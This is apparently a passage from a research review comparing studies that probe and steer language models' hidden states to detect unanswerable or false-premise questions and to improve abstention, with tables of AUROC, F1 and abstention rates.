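CREPE is a harder test because its sound and unsound questions come from the same forum and have similar wording. Wagner used 500 of each. The table gives the range of AUROC across the five models.

| Way of detecting a false premise | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Output confidence, trained classifier | 0.50–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether it can answer correctly | 0.54–0.66 |
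| Asking the model whether the question has a false premise | 0.43–0.67 |
| Word counts | 0.59 |
| Hidden state, trained classifier | 0.69–0.73 |
| Hidden state, difference between class averages | 0.74–0.78 |

Scores fell from 0.97–0.99 on SelfAware to 0.69–0.73 on CREPE, which suggests that much of the success on SelfAware came from recognising types of question. The CREPE scores are still better than those from word counts or any that Wagner got from the models' outputs.

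A weak signal could mean that these models represent false premises poorly, or that they haven't learned the facts needed to detect them. To reject the question about how power plants store current, a model must have learned that power plants don't store it. CREPE can't separate the two explanations, because nobody checked whether the models had learned the relevant facts.

Wagner then prompted two models to point out any false assumption instead of answering, to test whether this would bring out information the models already contained. The test used 120 questions with false premises and 120 sound ones, none of which had been used to train the probe.

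| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: false premises challenged | Llama 3.1 8B: sound questions challenged | Qwen2.5 7B: false premises challenged | Qwen2.5 7B: sound questions challenged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Premise-checking prompt, every question | 74% | 57% | 76% | 78% |
| Premise-checking prompt, random questions | 26% | 20% | 27% | 27% |
| Premise-checking prompt, questions chosen by probe | 42% | 14% | 41% | 16% |

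When the prompt was added to every question, Llama challenged over half of the sound questions, in one case by denying that Neosporin is an antibiotic. Qwen challenged sound questions slightly more often than unsound ones. The prompt had made both models more likely to object, but they had little or no ability to distinguish sound questions from unsound ones.

The prompt worked better when the probe determined which questions received it. The share of Llama's challenges that were to false premises rose from 56% to 75%, and Qwen's share rose from 49% to 72%. (Wagner describes the improvement as roughly a tripling of precision, but these figures don't support that.) However, with this method both models missed more than half of the false premises.

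A model can also challenge a false premise without correcting it. With the prompt on every question, an automatic check against CREPE's reference corrections accepted Llama's challenge for 47% of the false-premise questions and Qwen's for 61%. The check wrongly rejected some valid paraphrases, but some of the other rejected challenges replaced one false claim with another.

### Transfer between kinds of unanswerability

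Kamiński and colleagues asked whether different kinds of unanswerable question share a signal with each other. They used six newer models with 8 to 31 billion parameters, and two datasets for each of three kinds:

- For information missing from the question, they used the maths sets SUM and UMWP.
- For information missing from a passage, they used SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several paragraphs. In their version of MuSiQue, each question appears once with all the paragraphs it needs and once with a needed paragraph swapped for a similar one.
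- For questions that nobody can answer, they used SelfAware and four of KUQ's categories (future, unsolved, controversial and counterfactual).

Each probe was trained on one dataset and applied unchanged to another. Probes typically reached an AUROC of about 0.95 on the dataset they were trained on. The table gives the AUROC ranges when they were applied to a different dataset.

| Training and test data | AUROC |
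|---|---|
| One maths set to the other | 0.77–0.97 |
| One passage set to the other | 0.77–0.90 |
| Maths to SQuAD 2.0, or the reverse | 0.38–0.94 |
| Maths to MuSiQue, or the reverse | 0.17–0.90 |
| SelfAware to SUM | 0.46–0.57 |

The first two rows are good evidence of a shared signal. Word counts don't help predict the label on SUM or on this version of MuSiQue, where matching questions appear with both labels, so vocabulary can't easily explain the transfer. The transfer also held in both directions and in all six models.

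Transfer between maths and passages was much less reliable. One probe had an AUROC of 0.17 on the new data, which is worse than the 0.5 expected with no transfer. It usually gave answerable questions higher scores for unanswerability than unanswerable ones.

Probes trained on SelfAware performed close to chance on SUM. Models might represent "nobody knows" and "something is missing" separately, or the probes might have learned the wrong distinction. A probe can succeed on SelfAware by distinguishing speculation from trivia, which doesn't help with the maths problems in SUM. Kamiński and colleagues tried several ways to tell which explanation was right.

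#### Removing the wording

KUQ and SelfAware share surface cues, so the team tried to remove those cues from the hidden states. They fitted a model to predict each hidden state from the question's words, subtracted the prediction, and trained new probes on what was left.

| Model | SelfAware to SUM, before | SelfAware to SUM, after | SelfAware and KUQ, after | SelfAware to both maths sets, after |
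|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

Transfer from SelfAware to SUM improved in every model, and by a lot in three of them. We would expect this if the original probes had relied on wording and missed a weaker signal that SelfAware and SUM share.

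The last two columns compare transfer within one kind of unanswerable question with transfer between kinds. If "nobody knows" had its own signal, SelfAware probes should work better on KUQ than on maths. In both Gemma models, they worked better on maths. In three other models, the difference was only 0.02. Only Granite had a clear gap in the expected direction.

The subtraction removes only what a simple model can predict from word counts, and a question can sound like trivia in other ways. Still, these results are the best reason to doubt that the two kinds are separate.

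#### Choosing a layer

Whether the signals count as separate also depends on which layer the probe uses. Kamiński and colleagues set a rule for this before running the first comparison, based on how much performance fell on other datasets. Four of the six models met the rule at the layer that worked best on four of the datasets. All six met it when the team chose each probe's layer using only that probe's training data.

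Adding the other two datasets changed the best common layer in three models, in one case from layer 20 to layer 29. The lowest score for transfer between maths and SQuAD 2.0 then fell from 0.66 to 0.38, although the questions and models were the same. A researcher who looked at only one layer could have reported either good transfer or almost none, depending on the layer.

#### Whitening

In the third check, the team calculated a direction for each kind of question, from the average hidden state for answerable questions to the average for unanswerable ones. A small angle between two directions suggests that a model represents the two kinds similarly. The "nobody knows" direction was 5 to 16 degrees further from the maths and passage directions than those two were from each other.

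However, angles depend on the scale of each coordinate, so directions in which hidden states vary widely for reasons unrelated to answerability can dominate the comparison. Whitening rescales the coordinates so that the hidden states vary equally in every direction. After whitening, the extra distance was between −2.4 and 1.4 degrees, and in no model was it larger than chance could explain.

Kamiński and colleagues conclude that probes transfer robustly within one kind of unanswerable question, and that it is unresolved whether different kinds have separate signals. That seems right. The raw results suggest separate signals, but each check weakened the evidence for them in at least some models.

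They also ran something like the missing fine-tuning experiment using probes, training each probe on all but one kind of unanswerable question and testing it on the kind left out. In five of the models, the AUROC on the left-out kind was 0.87–0.94 for passages, 0.67–0.80 for maths and 0.68–0.86 for SelfAware. These figures are upper limits, because the team reported whichever layer worked best on the test data. But they suggest that learning about missing information helps with SelfAware more than the reverse, perhaps because maths problems and passages offer fewer shortcuts in wording.

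#### Conversations

Even within one kind of unanswerable question, the signal may depend on format. Kamiński and colleagues built 423 conversations in which a user reveals a task one detail at a time. Probes trained on single questions did not reliably detect when the user had given enough information. At the middle and late layers, where they worked best on single questions, their AUROC was 0.20–0.55 in three of the four models tested.

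Probes trained on the conversations themselves reached about 0.93, but a classifier given only the words of the user's messages reached 0.91. So even those probes may have learned little beyond what can be inferred from the user's wording.

### Directions learned from passages

In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva tested transfer from passages to questions with no passage. They used a simpler tool than a trained classifier. If h is the hidden state for a question, the direction is

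v = mean(h for unanswerable questions) − mean(h for answerable questions),

and a new question's score is the size of its hidden state along v. Questions that score above a threshold count as unanswerable.

This gives one candidate direction for each layer and token position the researchers considered. They added each direction to the model's hidden states and picked the one that most increased the probability of the reply "unanswerable". They did this for four sets of questions with passages, then applied the resulting directions to SelfAware and CREPE. The scores are F1, in per cent.

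| Source of direction | SelfAware, original threshold | SelfAware, new threshold | CREPE, original threshold | CREPE, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 56.7 | 74.5 | 46.0 | 61.9 |
| RepLiQA | 54.1 | 78.7 | 36.9 | 61.2 |
| Natural Questions | 56.7 | 74.3 | 42.7 | 60.4 |
| MuSiQue | 46.0 | 71.3 | 35.6 | 59.1 |

With a new threshold, the directions worked fairly well on SelfAware. Overlapping questions probably don't explain this. SelfAware takes many of its answerable questions from SQuAD, which could have given the direction from SQuAD 2.0 an advantage, but the best direction came from RepLiQA, whose documents cover material that isn't on the web.

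Surface cues remain a possible explanation. The directions could not have learned SelfAware's style, but a direction from another dataset could still happen to separate trivia from philosophy. Such cues are less likely to help on CREPE, where the F1 scores were only 59–62. If F1 here is averaged over the two labels, as in the paper's main results, guessing would score about 50.

Wagner found a similar amount of transfer to CREPE with probes trained on SelfAware. They reached an AUROC of 0.65–0.70 on CREPE, compared with 0.69–0.73 for probes trained on CREPE itself. So much of the signal that simple probes use to detect false premises also appears in SelfAware, but that signal is weak even when the probes are trained on CREPE.

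#### The threshold does not carry over

The difference between the original and new thresholds may matter more for abstention training than the scores themselves. Setting a new threshold requires labelled examples from the new dataset. Without them, the directions performed close to chance on SelfAware and worse on CREPE. They still ranked unanswerable questions above answerable ones to some extent, but the original threshold was in the wrong place.

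Kamiński and colleagues had the same problem when they used probes to decide whether a model should answer. They tested each probe on a dataset that was not used to train it. With the probes, Qwen3.5 9B and Granite abstained on 94–99% of the maths problems and on none of the SQuAD 2.0 questions. Across all the datasets, Qwen abstained on 86% of unanswerable questions, but also on 64% of answerable ones. A one-line instruction to abstain when appropriate worked better in all four models they tested.

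A fine-tuned model could have the same difficulty. It might detect something useful in a kind of question it wasn't trained on, and still refuse nearly all such questions or nearly none. That would explain some of the general reluctance to answer in the fine-tuning experiments, although those experiments didn't measure hidden states.

### Changing the hidden states

These results show only that the information is present. Lavi and colleagues also tested whether changing the hidden states changes the model's response. Using questions with passages, they added their direction to the hidden states or subtracted it.

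| Change | Unanswerable: abstained | Answerable: abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Direction added strongly | 96.8% | 95.2% |
| Direction subtracted strongly | 19.4% | 2.0% |

The direction clearly affects whether the model abstains, but its effect is almost the same whether or not the passage contains the answer. It behaves like a general control for saying "unanswerable". The researchers also selected it for how well it produced that word, so it may partly measure the model's tendency to say it. It must also measure something else, because it detected unanswerable questions better than the models' own replies did.

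Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, made more targeted changes. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each hidden state down into a small number of active features from a dictionary of about 33,000. Their method has three steps:

1. They run the model on questions labelled as answerable or unanswerable, and keep only those it handles correctly.
2. They find the features that are most active when it abstains and those that are most active when it answers.
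3. On new questions, they strengthen the first group and weaken the second. The change is larger when the abstention features are already active.

For text, they found the features in Qwen3.5 2B using SUM, and then tested the model on other maths sets and on MuSiQue.

| Test set | Unanswerable: abstained | Answerable: correct |
|---|---|---|
| School maths with context deleted | 89.9% → 95.9% | 75.7% → 77.0% |
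| UMWP | 54.2% → 80.2% | 80.9% → 74.3% |
| Exam maths with context deleted | 68.9% → 88.4% | 57.3% → 56.4% |

On maths, abstention rose by much more than accuracy fell. On MuSiQue, abstention rose only from 83.3% to 85.7%, though it had less room to rise because the model already abstained on most of the unanswerable questions. The combined score for abstention and accuracy on MuSiQue fell from 61.1 to 59.9. Probes trained on maths showed the same pattern, transferring well to other maths questions but unreliably to MuSiQue.

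The team also tested LLaVA 1.6, which answers questions about images. Here the score is the share of pairs in which the model answered the sound version correctly and abstained on the flawed one. The last column gives the best result from filtering out low-confidence answers.

| Flaw | Unchanged model | With changed features | Best confidence filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question doesn't fit the image | 53.4% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
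| Answer options don't fit the question | 37.2% | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Correct option is missing | 24.6% | 30.2% | 41.3% |

Changing the features helped with all three flaws but beat the filter on only one. It did worst relative to the filter when the correct option was missing, even though a quarter of the unanswerable questions used to find the features had that flaw. The first step may have discarded many of those examples, because it kept only questions on which the model already abstained.

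Hasanov and colleagues conclude that different sources of unanswerability have their own signals rather than one shared signal. Their results only partly support this. The team used the same settings for all three flaws, so the uneven gains could also arise if a shared signal had to be adjusted by a different amount for each flaw.

### Signals that a model does not act on

A model can also carry an internal signal that a question is unanswerable without that signal having much effect on its final answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind UnknownBench, studied this in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, using five reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Most of the models failed to abstain on more than half of SUM's unanswerable problems, although the prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if information was missing.

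In some failures, the model made up the missing detail and gave an answer. In others, it kept repeating its reasoning until it ran out of tokens, often after noting that the problem couldn't be solved.

Liu and colleagues interrupted the models' reasoning at various points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had kept repeating the same reasoning, it correctly abstained at one of these points. They also trained probes on hidden states from the reasoning. The probes became more accurate as the reasoning went on, and by the end they classified over 80% of problems correctly in most models.

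The rise in accuracy is limited evidence of an earlier, unstated judgement, because the probes could be detecting the model's own comments. By the end of its output, a model may have written that the problem lacks information, and its hidden states will reflect that text.

More usefully, the team acted on this signal without retraining the models. They monitored the reasoning with a probe and, when a problem seemed unanswerable, encouraged the model to abstain.

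| Model | SUM, unanswerable: abstained | SUM, answerable: correct |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 16.9% → 60.9% | 62.0% → 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 21.1% → 73.9% | 69.7% → 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 37.0% → 74.3% | 70.4% → 68.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 47.2% → 75.3% | 60.9% → 61.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 54.2% → 78.2% | 66.6% → 65.0% |

Abstention rose by 24 to 53 points with little loss of accuracy, so the models' hidden states contained usable information that their answers had not reflected. But the probes were trained on SUM, so this result applies only to maths problems with missing information or other flaws.

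### What abstention training would use

Abstention training doesn't necessarily use the signals that a probe can find. A probe could probably tell from a hidden state whether a question is about sport, but that wouldn't mean the topic determines whether the model abstains. Wagner, and Kamiński and colleagues, both note that their experiments can't show what causes a model to abstain. The experiments that changed hidden states do show a causal effect, but only of changes the researchers chose. Fine-tuning might strengthen the same signal, use a different one, or create a new one.

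All five of these studies examined models as released, so they don't compare hidden states before and after abstention training. Such a comparison could distinguish between explanations that refusal rates leave open. R-Tuning's near-total refusal of unanswerable questions, for instance, could have come about in at least three ways:

- Training connected an existing signal to the words "I am unsure". Probes would then work about as well before training as after it, and the questions that the tuned model newly refused would be those with high scores beforehand.
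- Training taught the model to detect something new. Probes would then become more accurate, most clearly on matched questions such as CREPE's, where wording gives little away.
- Training lowered the general threshold for refusing. Probes would again work about as well as before, but refusals would rise even for questions with low scores.

One signal could drive refusals of obscure trivia and another could drive refusals of questions with false premises. To test this, researchers could train a model only on trivia it gets wrong, find the direction in its hidden states that now triggers "I don't know" on such questions, and remove it. If both kinds of refusal disappeared, both would depend on that direction. If only the trivia refusals disappeared, the model would be using something else to reject false premises. The experiment would also need answerable questions as controls, because removing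 a direction that simply makes the model say "I don't know" would reduce refusals of every kind.
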